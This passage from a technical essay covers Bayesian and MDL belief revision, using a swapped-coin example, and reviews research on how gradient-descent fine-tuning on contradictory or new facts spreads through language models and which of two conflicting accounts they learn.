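| Swap after toss 64 | 69.7 | 10.0 | 79.7 |

If there was one coin, the next toss has a 0.65 probability of heads. If there was a swap, only the last 16 tosses count, and the probability is 5/18, or 0.28. Weighting each prediction by the probability of its case gives 0.81 × 0.65 + 0.19 × 0.28, or about 0.58. Another 16 tosses with 4 heads would raise the ratio to about 15,000 to 1 and the probability of a swap to 0.94, and the averaged prediction would drop to 0.28. The reasoner changes its beliefs only a little at first, then mostly disregards the old tosses if the new pattern continues.

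Toss 64 was a natural place to look for a swap because the first batch ended there. A reasoner who searched all 79 gaps between tosses for the best place would also have to count the bits needed to name the gap, about 6.3 if all gaps are equally likely.

Bayes' rule is itself a form of minimal change. Of all distributions Q over the hypotheses, the posterior gives the smallest value of

Σ Q(H) [−ln P(D|H)] + D(Q‖P)

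where P is the prior. The sum adds the expected loss on the new data to the KL divergence from the old beliefs. Raising the probability of a swap from 0.001 to 0.19 costs 0.85 nats of divergence and reduces the expected loss by 1.05 nats. Raising it to 0.5 would cost 2.76 nats and save only 2.73. Unlike AGM, this sum states how much change a given improvement in fit is worth.

Selecting a model by MDL would pick the single coin and predict 0.65 instead of the averaged 0.58. Vitányi and Li give a simpler example, in which a coin's chance of heads is 1/3 with probability 2/3, and 2/3 with probability 1/3. The more probable hypothesis predicts heads with probability 1/3, but the correct prediction is the average, 4/9. Averaging is the better policy for prediction if the probabilities are right, but a single model is easier to store and understand. Grünwald mentions biologists reconstructing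 evolutionary trees, who would find a mixture of several trees almost impossible to interpret.

### Where the prior comes from

The conclusion about the coin depends heavily on the prior. At prior odds of 1 to 10, the probability of a swap would be 0.96 instead of 0.19. The reasoner can take the prior odds from a record of how often people swap coins, but often there is no such record.

The choice of prior matters less for the coin's bias, because the data soon outweigh it. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative to the uniform prior, changes the rule to (k + ½)/(n + 1). This moves the prediction from 0.70 to 0.72 after 6 heads in 8 tosses, but only from 0.742 to 0.746 after 48 in 64. The effect can be larger in complicated models. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) reviews studies of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how variables depend on one another.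 In those studies, the usual Bayesian scores failed when the prior was a poor match for the source of the data, while MDL scores stayed close to the Bayesian score with a well-matched prior.

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed a prior meant to suit any problem. It bases a sequence's probability on the lengths of the programs that make a universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, produce it. Sequences with short programs get high priors. A program's length depends on the programming language. According to the invariance theorem, switching between two general-purpose languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, however long the data. The constant hardly matters for a long enough sequence. But only 2.1 bits separate the two explanations of the coin, so a language that described a swap in three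 fewer bits would reverse their ranking.

Grünwald replies that modern MDL doesn't allow just any code. For each model, it uses the code with the smallest worst-case regret, so the designer has no choice to make when the list of suitable models is finite. He concedes that some arbitrariness returns when the list is infinite. Some also remains for neural networks. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that the invariance result holds for some two-part codes, and applies the idea to transformers. But the designer still has wide freedom in specifying the code, and the prior over the weights determines which networks count as simple.

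### Uncertain evidence

So far the reasoner has been certain of its data. Suppose instead that a bystander, in poor light, thinks he saw someone swap the coin. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, now called Jeffrey conditioning. The experience gives some statement E a new probability q, and every other statement A adjusts to it:

P_new(A) = q P(A|E) + (1 − q) P(A|¬E)

If the glimpse raises the probability of a swap from 0.19 to 0.6, the probability of heads becomes 0.6 × 0.28 + 0.4 × 0.65, or about 0.43. The rule reduces to ordinary conditioning when q is 1. With a smaller q, it rules out no possibility, so later evidence can still correct a false report. Ordinary conditioning does not allow this correction, which is why it failed in Baccini and colleagues' counterexample.

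Jeffrey's rule provides no way to find q. The order of the evidence can also matter. If one glimpse sets the probability of a swap to 0.6 and another then sets it to 0.3, the reasoner ends at 0.3, but it would end at 0.6 if the glimpses came in the opposite order. The order stops mattering if the reasoner instead records the factor by which each glimpse multiplies the odds. Raising the probability from 0.19 to 0.6 multiplies the odds by about 6, and a second, independent glimpse of the same strength would raise the probability to about 0.9. The reasoner still needs a model of its sources to choose these factors. If it has one, ordinary Bayesian updating on the reports is enough, as with the bridge sensors.

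### When every hypothesis is wrong

Bayes' rule and MDL compare only the hypotheses they are given. Suppose a machine produces heads and tails in strict alternation for 80 tosses. Under the one-coin hypothesis, the prediction stays near 0.5 and the sequence takes 82.8 bits, the same as 40 heads and 40 tails in random order. A model of how often each toss differs from the last describes the sequence in 7.3 bits. A reasoner without that model would become ever more certain that the coin was fair and would never notice the pattern. Grünwald concludes from Rissanen's philosophy that calling data noisy means only that the current models cannot compress them, and that another model may still do so.

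When all the hypotheses are wrong, the score doesn't always find the best of them. Grünwald and Roos describe constructed examples in which MDL and Bayesian inference keep selecting a poor model no matter how much data arrive, even though a better one is on the list. Later work found a similar problem in ordinary linear regression, where even with a finite list MDL may select very bad models at fairly large sample sizes before settling on the best one. Some reported failures are less fundamental. Grünwald notes that one well-known case disappeared when other researchers used a more reasonable code.

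The usual guarantees rely on a theorem about the true distribution. If that distribution is on the list, any other distribution fixed in advance has at most a 2^−K chance of describing the data in at least K fewer bits. For example, if the coin were fair, the prequential code would have had at most about a 1 in 580 chance of saving the 9.2 bits it saved on the first 64 tosses. If the true distribution is not on the list, the bound may not hold for the best available approximation, so worse models can beat it by luck more often.

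Grünwald and Roos describe a repair that raises every likelihood to a power η, usually below 1, and learns η from the data with the Safe Bayesian algorithm. For the coin, an η of ½ makes each toss count as half a toss, so the 64 tosses have the weight of 32 and the reasoner becomes confident more slowly. This reduces the damage from a wrong model but does not supply the missing model.

### The cost of the calculation

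No program can find the shortest description of every possible dataset, so Solomonoff's ideal cannot be computed even with unlimited time. Practical MDL considers only a class of descriptions it can search, so it will miss some patterns. That search can still take a lot of computation. If a model can include or leave out each of p variables, there are 2^p models to compare, which is more than a million for 20 variables. Statisticians often use the lasso instead, a faster method that penalises the total size of a model's coefficients. Grünwald and Roos cite proofs that under some conditions the lasso also minimises a description length.

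For a neural network, even writing down L(M) is difficult, because the number of bits depends on how precisely one states each weight. Grünwald and Roos explain that some trained networks lie in a flat region, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the error. Rough values are enough to describe such a network, so its description is shorter. A later section discusses the experimental question of whether training tends to find networks with short descriptions.

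Yang and colleagues use the prequential code, which avoids having to describe the weights. A network predicts each block of training labels after training only on the earlier blocks, and the regret is the total loss minus the final network's loss on the same labels. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small images, this regret had a correlation above 0.9 with the networks' generalisation error. The measure needs no separate test set, but it requires repeated training on growing portions of the data.

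## What does gradient descent do with data that contradicts a network?

Engineers rarely compute any of these scores when they correct a large neural network. They collect examples of the right answer and train the network on them by gradient descent, which lowers the loss on those examples regardless of what else changes. A little calculus shows how strongly one contradictory example changes the network and how far the change spreads.

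### The size of the push

A language model gives each possible next word a raw score called a logit, and turns the logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the next word in the training text is t, the log loss is −ln pₜ, which equals −zₜ + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Differentiating with respect to any logit zᵢ gives

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for the word in the text and 0 for every other word. Gradient descent moves against the gradient. It therefore pushes the logit of the word in the text up by an amount proportional to 1 − pₜ, and pushes every other logit down in proportion to that word's probability.

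Suppose a route planner built on a language model trains on the sentence "North Bridge is closed". The push on "closed" is 0.99 if the model gave that word a probability of 0.01, 0.5 if it gave 0.5, and only 0.01 if it gave 0.99. Sentences the model already predicts well hardly change it.

The push on the other words distinguishes contradiction from ignorance. If the planner gave "open" a probability of 0.95, training pushes "open" down by 0.95 while it pushes "closed" up by 0.99. If the planner had no information about the bridge and spread its probability evenly over 100 words, training would push "closed" up by the same amount but push each of the other 99 words down by only 0.01. The vector of pushes has a length of about 1.37 in the first case and 1.00 in the second. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls the first case a "confident conflict", in which the network concentrates its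 probability on a few words and the text contains a different one, and identifies such conflicts as a primary source of catastrophic forgetting.

The formula has no term for the reliability of the source. A notice from the city and a rumour from a shopkeeper produce the same push if their wording and the planner's probabilities are the same. The formula also has no term for the amount of evidence behind the old belief. Under the counting rule from the previous section, one more tail lowers the predicted probability of heads by 0.011 after 48 heads in 64 tosses, but by 0.064 after 6 heads in 8. Two networks that started with the counting rule's predictions of 0.74 and 0.70 would receive nearly equal pushes, also 0.74 and 0.70.

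Past evidence still has some effect, because repeated training makes a network more confident. For example, a planner might have a single weight, the logit for "open" against "closed", and a step size of 0.1. It needs about 10,000 examples of an open bridge to go from even odds to a probability of 0.999, because each push is smaller than the last. Each example of a closed bridge then gives a push between 0.5 and 1, so about 80 of them bring the planner back to even odds, whereas the counting rule would require about 10,000.

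The fast reversal is sometimes right. A reasoner that allowed for a closure, as the one in the previous section allowed for a swapped coin, would also change its prediction quickly after 80 independent reports, but not if all 80 repeated the shopkeeper's claim. Gradient descent makes the same updates in both cases.

In *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification*, Jung, Cho and Yun (2025) proved that confidence also grows slowly in a broader class of models. They studied linear classifiers, which sort inputs into two groups by a weighted sum, and trained them on several tasks in rotation. When a single set of weights can classify every task's data correctly, the weights eventually grow with the logarithm of the number of training rounds. The logarithm of 1,000,000 is twice that of 1,000, so increasing training from 1,000 rounds to 1,000,000 only about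 doubles the weights.

When no set of weights can satisfy all the tasks, training on them in rotation converges to the weights with the lowest total loss, provided the steps are small enough. A planner that kept receiving three reports of an open bridge for every report of a closed one would settle near a 0.75 probability that the bridge is open. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reach this balance because it doesn't revisit the old examples.

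### How the change spreads

A network uses the same weights for many inputs, so a correction to one answer also moves others. Let f(x) be the network's output for an input x, and let e(x) be the error, meaning the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. One training step on x changes the weights by −η e(x) ∇f(x). For another input x′, the output then changes by approximately

Δf(x′) ≈ −η K(x′, x) e(x), where K(x′, x) = ∇f(x′) · ∇f(x)

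The function K, called a kernel, measures how much the outputs for x and x′ depend on the same weights in the same way. If K is positive, the output for x′ moves in the same direction as the output for x. If K is zero, the output for x′ doesn't change, and if K is negative, it moves in the opposite direction. The formula is accurate for small steps and exact for linear models, where K(x′, x) is x′ · x. The change in the output for x′ doesn't depend on whether the old output was correct.

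A planner with two weights shows how gradient descent can affect a correct belief. The planner estimates a trip's length as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₁ is the minutes needed to reach the river and w₂ is the minutes of delay at the bridge. Its weights are (2, 0), so it predicts two minutes on the road and no delay. A trip that uses both the road and the bridge, with (x₁, x₂) = (1, 1), takes four minutes instead of the predicted two.

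With the loss ½(f − 4)² and a step size of 0.25, the first step moves the weights to (2.5, 0.5) and the second to (2.75, 0.75). Further steps bring them closer to (3, 1), which predicts four minutes for the trip. Every step is a multiple of (1, 1), so training ends at the solution nearest to the starting point. The weights move a distance of 1.41, compared with 2 to reach (2, 2), which fits the new trip equally well.

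But the prediction for (1, 0), a trip that stops at the river, has risen from two minutes to three. This matches the kernel, since K is 1 between this trip and the new one and 2 between the new one and itself, so the prediction for the shorter trip moves half as far. If drivers had timed the river road a thousand times, (2, 2) would be the better repair, since it keeps the road at two minutes and assigns the whole delay to the bridge. Gradient descent splits the delay evenly because the new trip's two inputs are equal, so every step changes both weights by the same amount.

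The split therefore depends on the units. Suppose the engineers had recorded a bridge crossing as 10 instead of 1. The new trip becomes (1, 10), and gradient descent ends at about (2.02, 0.198), which raises the prediction for the shorter trip by only about a second. The evidence is the same, but almost all of the correction now goes to the bridge. Making the smallest change to the weights does not, in general, change the network's beliefs as little as possible.

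Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, applied a version of the kernel account to facts in language models. They treat the model as a memory that links each subject, such as Milan, to an answer, such as Italy. Each subject has a vector k, its key, and each answer has a vector u. Suppose the model trains on a new fact with subject j and answer a. For an old subject h, the logit of any answer y then changes by about

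η × [u_y · (u_a − ū)] × [k_j · k_h]

where ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them for subject j. The difference u_a − ū is the push from the first derivation, written in terms of answer vectors. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Teaching the model that an invented town called Bergadena is in Greece should therefore also push Milan towards Greece, to the extent that the model represents the two names similarly.

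To test this, the researchers trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, on facts about invented places in real countries. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones (Bergadena combines Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes as names. The model learned all the invented facts in both cases. After training on a million facts, its accuracy on questions it had previously answered correctly fell by 39 percentage points when the places had realistic names and by at most 4 when they had codes.

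They then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each realistic name with pieces of code. With 10,000 facts of each kind, the damage followed the similarity between the names' internal vectors and those of real cities, which the researchers had measured before training:

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
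| Realistic, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is good evidence that overlap matters, since the number of facts and the training were the same in every row. The formula predicts which kinds of fact do more damage, but not how much.

The same study also bears on the two-weight example. When the researchers penalised the distance the weights moved, the loss on known facts stayed near 10 points, and a stronger penalty reduced it but also made the model worse at learning the new facts. A penalty on changes in the model's output probabilities, one of the protective methods covered later, greatly reduced the loss while still letting the model learn.

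### Priming

A new fact can also turn up in answers where it doesn't belong, an effect that Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) call priming in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They trained a model on a short text containing the claim that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. The model then gave vermilion as a colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

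The researchers had another language model write 1,320 such texts around 12 keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. Each keyword appeared in 110 texts, which ranged from plain facts through fantastical stories and falsehoods to randomly shuffled words. In a separate experiment for each text, they trained a model on ordinary material in batches of eight examples and replaced one example with that text in each of 20 to 40 consecutive batches. The models came from Google's PaLM-2 and Gemma families and Meta's Llama family.

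To measure priming, they used sentence openings on the keyword's theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is", and compared the keyword's probability before and after training:

S = average over openings of P_after(keyword | opening) / P_before(keyword | opening)

A score of 1 means no change. A score of 100 could mean a rise from 0.001 percent to 0.1 percent, which a user would seldom notice, or from 0.1 percent to 10 percent. When the researchers sampled text from PaLM-2, the keyword did appear more often as the score rose.

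Of eight text properties measured before training, the probability the model gave to the keyword at its place in the text best predicted priming. Texts caused priming when this probability was below about 0.001 and very little when it was above. The threshold was similar in all three model families. All 110 texts for a keyword used the same test openings, so the rarity of the word itself cannot explain the pattern within each group. Three presentations of a text, spaced 20 batches apart, were enough to produce this pattern. Priming was much weaker on other themes, so a text about vermilion had little effect on sentences about countries or jobs.

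The push formula doesn't explain the threshold on its own. A keyword with a probability of 0.0001 gets a push of 0.9999, hardly more than the 0.9 for a keyword with a probability of 0.1. But the less likely keyword's logit has to rise about 7 units further before the word becomes likely, so its pushes stay large for longer. If that caused the priming, a model should show more priming as it memorises the text. Sun and colleagues checked this over the first five training steps and found that memorisation and priming rose together in PaLM-2, but not in Gemma or Llama. They say the mechanism is still unknown.

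They also found two ways to reduce priming. The first rewrites the text so that its surprise builds gradually. One text claimed that the primary colour of a ripe banana is vermilion. The new version said that a ripe banana, instead of its typical yellow, is a bright red-orange, more accurately described as vermilion. The earlier words make the keyword much more probable. For the texts that had caused the most priming, these "stepping stones" lowered the priming score by a median of 75 percent in PaLM-2 and 50 percent in Gemma-2b and Llama-7b, and the models still learned the original claim. Texts chosen for their extreme scores might score lower after any rewording, but simply rewording them reduced priming less, as did adding consequences of the claim. This makes it more likely that the keyword's low probability is a cause of priming.

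The second remedy changes the update instead of the text. After training, Sun and colleagues compared each weight with its earlier value and cancelled the largest 8 percent of the changes. In PaLM-2, this cut priming by a median of 96 percent while leaving memorisation of the text and performance on Wikipedia articles largely intact. Cancelling only 4 percent had a mild effect. Gemma-2b and Llama-7b also showed less priming and kept the new text. The smaller changes were evidently enough to store the text, which is surprising because earlier work had found that the largest changes account for most of what a network learns. When the researchers kept only the largest 15 percent, the model retained both the text and the priming.

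### Contradictory facts and new facts

Sun and colleagues measured surprise, which shuffled words can cause as easily as a false claim. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025) compared facts that contradict a model's knowledge with facts that only add to it. Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues first trained a model on 2,000 facts, then on 1,000 new ones about invented people and places. In the contradiction experiments, they then trained it on statements that contradicted facts from the second group. In every case, they measured how many of the first 2,000 facts the model still got right. None of the later statements concerned those facts.

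After training on the 1,000 new facts, GPT-2 small, the smallest of the models, still got about 93 percent of the old ones right. It got 18 percent right after 1,000 contradictions, 24 percent after 100, and 11 percent after only 10. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J-6B also kept most of their old knowledge after new facts and lost much of it after contradictions.

Some of the damage in these results may come from longer training rather than from contradiction itself. When the researchers trained all the weights, the models needed about twice as many passes through the data to learn contradictions as to learn new facts, and longer training moves the weights further. A second experiment partly addresses this objection by using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, with the same settings for both kinds of fact. The contradictions still did great damage, even though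 the models learned them poorly.

Another odd result is that ten contradictions did more harm than a thousand. Repetition may be the reason. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that 24 training steps on one repeated sentence moved a model's weights further than 24 steps on varied examples. Clemente and colleagues tried batches of 10 and 100 only with contradictions, so it is unclear how much harm ten new facts would do if repeated as often.

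The kernel between the old facts and the contradictions can be nonzero even though their topics were unrelated. Both sets were short statements of similar form, and a network may use many of the same weights to complete them. Clemente and colleagues tried to avoid this overlap by training only neurons (the network's individual units) that earlier training had used little. When they trained GPT-2 small on ten contradictions and updated only 8,000 such neurons, it kept 91 percent of the old facts but learned only 2 percent of the contradictions. When they instead updated 8,000 neurons chosen for their relevance to the contradictions, it learned 99 percent of the contradictions and kept 60 percent of the old facts.

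### Newer and larger models

GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-J (2021) are far smaller than current leading models. Later experiments confirm that fine-tuning can damage unrelated knowledge in larger models, but they give less support to the claim that fine-tuning on new facts avoids this damage.

Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 8,000 facts the models already got right and 8,000 they did not. In the smallest model, accuracy on other well-known facts first rose to 93 percent as it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unfamiliar facts. Accuracy did not fall this way without the unfamiliar facts. The larger models behaved similarly. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports a comparable loss with codes for biological terms. A model that had 43 codes right before fine-tuning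 lost 24 of them, and codes included in the training were 90 percent less likely to be lost.

Kaplan and colleagues' result may differ from Clemente and colleagues' because of the data. Kaplan and colleagues used eight times as many new facts, all about real people and places. Clemente and colleagues used invented names such as Sylvan Myrthil, which a model may represent quite differently from the real names in the old facts. If the overlap account is right, such names should do less damage.

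The largest models in this line of work appear in Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*. The study used three Qwen models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights and Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion. The researchers used LoRA to train them on false replacements for known facts, such as Lyon as the capital of France. They then retested each model on facts it had previously gotten right. Two facts counted as linked if they shared a person, place or thing, and the researchers followed chains of up to five links.

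In the 9-billion-parameter model, 94 percent of correct answers one link away became wrong, as did 75 percent of those five links away. Across all four models, the share was about 36 percent. The errors spread least in the smallest model, so size alone gave no protection. An answer counted as correct only if it matched an accepted name, so some of these errors could reflect a change in how the model phrases its answers.

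They also trained two of the models on batches of 100 false facts from public test collections, then retested them on facts about other subjects. After a batch from the CounterFact collection, the 9-billion Qwen model got 90 percent of those other facts wrong and Gemma got 77 percent wrong. After a batch from MQuAKE-CF, Qwen again got 90 percent wrong, but Gemma got only 9 percent wrong. So contradictory training can do severe damage or rather little in a 2026 model, depending on the model and the facts. Zhang and colleagues did not run the same test with facts that were new but not contradictory, so their results don't show how much of the damage comes from contradiction.

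Facts that share their answer with many others, such as those whose answer is France, were damaged most. The researchers suggest that such facts also share internal pathways with many others, which would fit the kernel account. Similar spelling explained little, since the correlation between how similar two names were and the chance of an error was only 0.05. This does not contradict the Bergadena experiment, which measured overlap by the similarity of the model's internal vectors, not spelling.

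A wrong answer after training doesn't prove that the network has lost the fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* interprets forgetting in its experiments as lost access, because the model could no longer answer questions about a fact but still gave a high probability to a statement of it. The paper calls this evidence indirect, because it rests on one statement per fact and doesn't show that the answers could be recovered.

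### Detecting a conflict before training

Engineers can often tell whether a statement conflicts with a network before they train on it. The simplest check is to run the network on the statement and look at the probabilities the network assigns. A low probability for the stated answer signals surprise, and a high probability for some other answer suggests a conflict.

Clemente and colleagues automated a richer version of this check. They collected statements that were familiar to GPT-2 small, were new to it or contradicted what it had learned. For each statement, they recorded the activity in every layer and the gradients that training would produce, without changing any weights. A simple classifier sorted the statements into the three groups with 94.7 percent accuracy, compared with about a third for guessing. When they first fine-tuned the model on the familiar facts, accuracy rose to 99.5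 percent. On the original model, a classifier that used only the output probabilities was more accurate than the first classifier, at 98.3 percent.

The task was probably easier than it would be in practice. Many of the new statements contained obviously fictional details, such as a university reached through "the Cloud Realms", so a classifier could recognise some of them by their strangeness. Real updates also include partial conflicts, but the study treated every statement as either conflicting or not.

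A system that detects a conflict doesn't have to overwrite the old statement. Clemente and colleagues suggest it could keep both statements, each with its context, as people did when astronomers stopped classifying Pluto as a planet. That works when the world or a definition has changed. When one of the statements was false from the start, the system also has to decide which one, and the classifier doesn't help with that.

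## Which of two contradictory accounts does a network learn?

Training data often contains both sides of a conflict. A route planner might be trained on some web pages that describe North Bridge as open to cars and others that describe it as a footbridge. If training mixes these pages thoroughly, the planner minimizes log loss by matching the frequency of each claim, so it should give each a probability of 0.5 if the pages are evenly split. If it consistently favors one claim, something other than the count is affecting what it learns. One account may be simpler or more internally consistent, or its pages may look more reliable.

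### Simplicity bias

Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, which is known as simplicity bias. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises some of the evidence. Kalimeris and colleagues found that networks improve early in training mostly by learning what a linear classifier could learn, and learn more complex functions later. Shah and colleagues found that the bias can persist even when a complicated feature separates two groups by a wider gap than a simple one does. They also found that the bias can make networks generalise worse on difficult or noisy tasks.

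More data can overcome a network's bias toward simplicity. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) explain the bias using minimum description length. Their theory predicts that a network will rely on a simple but misleading shortcut until it has enough data to justify a more complex feature. On a partly artificial benchmark, networks switched features in the same order as an ideal compressor.

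Gradient descent can produce a simplicity bias without measuring simplicity at all. Suppose the planner has a table showing how strongly the delays on each pair of streets go together. Two patterns account for the whole table. Rush hour slows every street and has a strength of 4, while the bridge closure slows only a few streets and has a strength of 1. The planner has to reproduce the table as UUᵀ, a grid of weights U multiplied by its own transpose (the same grid with rows and columns swapped). If the weights start out aligned with the two patterns, the learned strength w of each pattern follows its own equation:

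dw/dt = 2w(s − w)

Here s is the pattern's true strength and t is training time. While w is small, it grows exponentially at a rate of 2s, so the stronger pattern grows much faster. If both patterns start at 0.001, the rush-hour pattern reaches half its true strength at t = 1.04 and the closure pattern at t = 3.45. At t = 2, the planner has learned over 99 percent of the rush-hour pattern and 5 percent of the closure pattern. If training stopped there, the planner would have a simple table containing little besides the rush-hour pattern.

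*Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proves that if the starting weights are small enough and the patterns all differ in strength, training passes through the best one-pattern approximation of the table, then the best two-pattern approximation, and so on. This requires small starting weights. If both patterns start at 0.5, the closure reaches 62 percent of its full strength by the time rush hour reaches half of its own.

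This proof covers factoring a table, which is far simpler than training a language model. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that researchers have proposed a similar step-by-step process to explain simplicity bias in several types of network. It also warns that this literature uses "simple" in several senses that are not equivalent.

If the same process operates in language models, they should learn a rule that explains thousands of answers before an error that explains only one. But they would learn a false rule just as early if it explained as many answers. The process also determines only the order of learning, since the planner learns the closure too with enough training.

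### Why pairwise tests mislead

In the preprint *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), Konstantin Krestnikov tested what happens when the rival accounts are equally common. He trained transformers from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each problem appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one, in the same format.

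In one version of the data, the errors were random. A correct solution might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 15, and the wrong one to 2x + 11. In another version, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. Krestnikov calls these errors coherent.

The usual way to test which answer a model prefers is to compare the probability it gives the correct answer with the probability it gives one wrong answer. This is misleading when a problem has many possible wrong answers. Suppose there are twelve possible errors, about the average in Krestnikov's main experiment. A model that has learned only that half the solutions are wrong, and not which error goes with which problem, would give the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error about 0.04. In a comparison with any single error, the correct answer would have 92 percent of the two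 answers' combined probability, even though the model gives correct and wrong answers equal probability overall. Krestnikov calls this mass splitting, because the errors divide their probability mass among themselves.

His own measure adds up all the errors:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ)]

The sum covers every wrong answer his error generator could have produced for the problem. A model that copies frequencies scores 50 percent no matter how many errors are possible.

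### What the models preferred

The table gives the results for four models built like GPT-2. Pair accuracy is the percentage of problems on which the model gave the correct solution a higher probability per character than the wrong one in the data. The last column includes only problems whose correct and wrong solutions have the same length, because shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities.

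| Weights in the model | Pair accuracy, random errors | Share, random errors | Share, one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

Pair accuracy suggests that every model strongly preferred correct solutions to random errors. The share measure shows this preference only in the largest model, by 9 points. But small models also give some probability to many wrong answers that never appeared in training, which together lower the share, so a low share doesn't show that these models preferred errors. On a related set of problems with no errors in the data, where a perfect model would score 100 percent, the smallest model scored 64.1 percent and the largest 99.7 percent.

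On a second collection of problems, the model with 86 million weights scored a similar 59.4 percent, and the preference appeared in models with at least 12 million weights. It also persisted when errors outnumbered correct solutions. With four random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-weight model scored 36.1 percent, compared with the 20 percent that copying frequencies would give.

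The models showed no such preference for the truth over a coherent false rule. Krestnikov found the same with ordinary prose, using 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. In half the training text, Krestnikov replaced each name with the same substitute throughout, so France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. The models preferred the true version of a new paragraph in 46 to 49 percent of pairs. Mass splitting cannot affect this result, because each paragraph had only one false version.

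One exception was a false rule, tested in a separate experiment, that added the same fixed amount to the first multiplication in each problem and left the later steps correct. The correct answer's share was 55.6 percent in the largest of the four models and 62.6 percent in the smallest. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this, so it remains unclear which false rules a network will learn as readily as the truth.

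Mass splitting distorts the measurement of a preference, but it can still improve a model's answers. A model that always gives its most probable answer can be right with only 40 percent of its probability on the truth if the other 60 percent is spread over a dozen errors. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models write their own solutions, the one trained on random errors got 52.8 percent right and the one trained on a false rule got 35.5 percent. Errors that disagree with one another therefore do less harm to the answers, even where the share shows no preference for the truth.

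### Predictable errors

Krestnikov's original explanation was compression. A correct rule generates thousands of answers from a short description, whereas the network has to memorise random errors one by one. A false rule can be as short as the true one, in which case compression favours neither. This explanation fits the main results, but it predicts that a longer false rule puts the false answers at a greater disadvantage, and two experiments failed to confirm that.

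In the first, he increased the number of false rules and assigned one to each problem at random. Going from one rule to two raised pair accuracy from 47 to 79 percent, but the share barely changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 percent, so the whole rise came from mass splitting. An earlier version of the paper had presented that rise as central evidence.

The second experiment used a single false rule with a longer or shorter list of numbers to memorise. As the list grew from 1 number to 64, the correct answer's advantage over the one false answer in the data rose steadily, but the correct answer's share against all possible false answers fell slightly, from 55.6 to 51.3 percent. Krestnikov withdrew the claims that preference increases with the length of the false account's description, that models prefer truth to random errors at every size, and that they give coherent errors more probability than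 the truth. Despite the paper's title, he now treats compression as an interpretation that his experiments do not measure.

The share did depend on whether a model could predict which error would appear. In a further experiment, Krestnikov created false answers to multiplication problems by adding one of ten fixed numbers to the correct product. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of the ten to add, so a model could learn the connection. Harder versions used the sum of two or three digits. He tested the models on new problems and compared the correct answer with the same set of about 17 possible errors, except in the row for one false rule, where only one error was possible.

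| How the data chose the false answer | Share for the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By a calculation no model learned | 53.2–56.1% |
| By the sum of three digits | 47.6–48.8% |
| By the sum of two digits | 48.6–49.2% |
| By one digit | 43.1–44.7% |
| By one false rule for all problems | 49.3–50.7% |

These models used the design of Qwen3, a more recent open model, and had between 418 million and 3.08 billion weights. The gap between random and one-digit errors appeared at every size. Krestnikov ran the two- and three-digit versions only on models with 418 million and 474 million weights.

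A share below 50 percent doesn't mean that the models had adopted the false answers. At 474 million weights, the correct answer got 65 percent of the probability divided between it and the particular false answer in the data. Its overall share fell below half because other errors also received some probability. The models may simply have had less confidence in the correct answer, and the saved results cannot rule this out. The random and one-digit versions also used different sets of problems, which may have differed in difficulty.

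The design of the network may also matter. On new problems with random errors, the correct answer's share was 51.2 percent for a GPT-2-style model with 413 million weights and 56.8 percent for a Qwen3-style model of nearly the same size. All these models are far smaller than current commercial ones, and Krestnikov makes no claims about those. His results show that a preference for truth is not built into next-word training. The preference was modest where it appeared, and a predictable error usually removed it.

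### Frequency

A network can easily come to prefer whichever account is more common in its training data. Krestnikov varied the proportions of correct solutions and solutions following a coherent false rule in the data for his smallest model. When 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72 percent of pairs, and at 80 percent it preferred it in 90 percent of pairs. A model that copied frequencies perfectly would give the false solution a probability of 0.6 in the first case and therefore prefer it in every pair, so Krestnikov's model was not exaggerating the majority.

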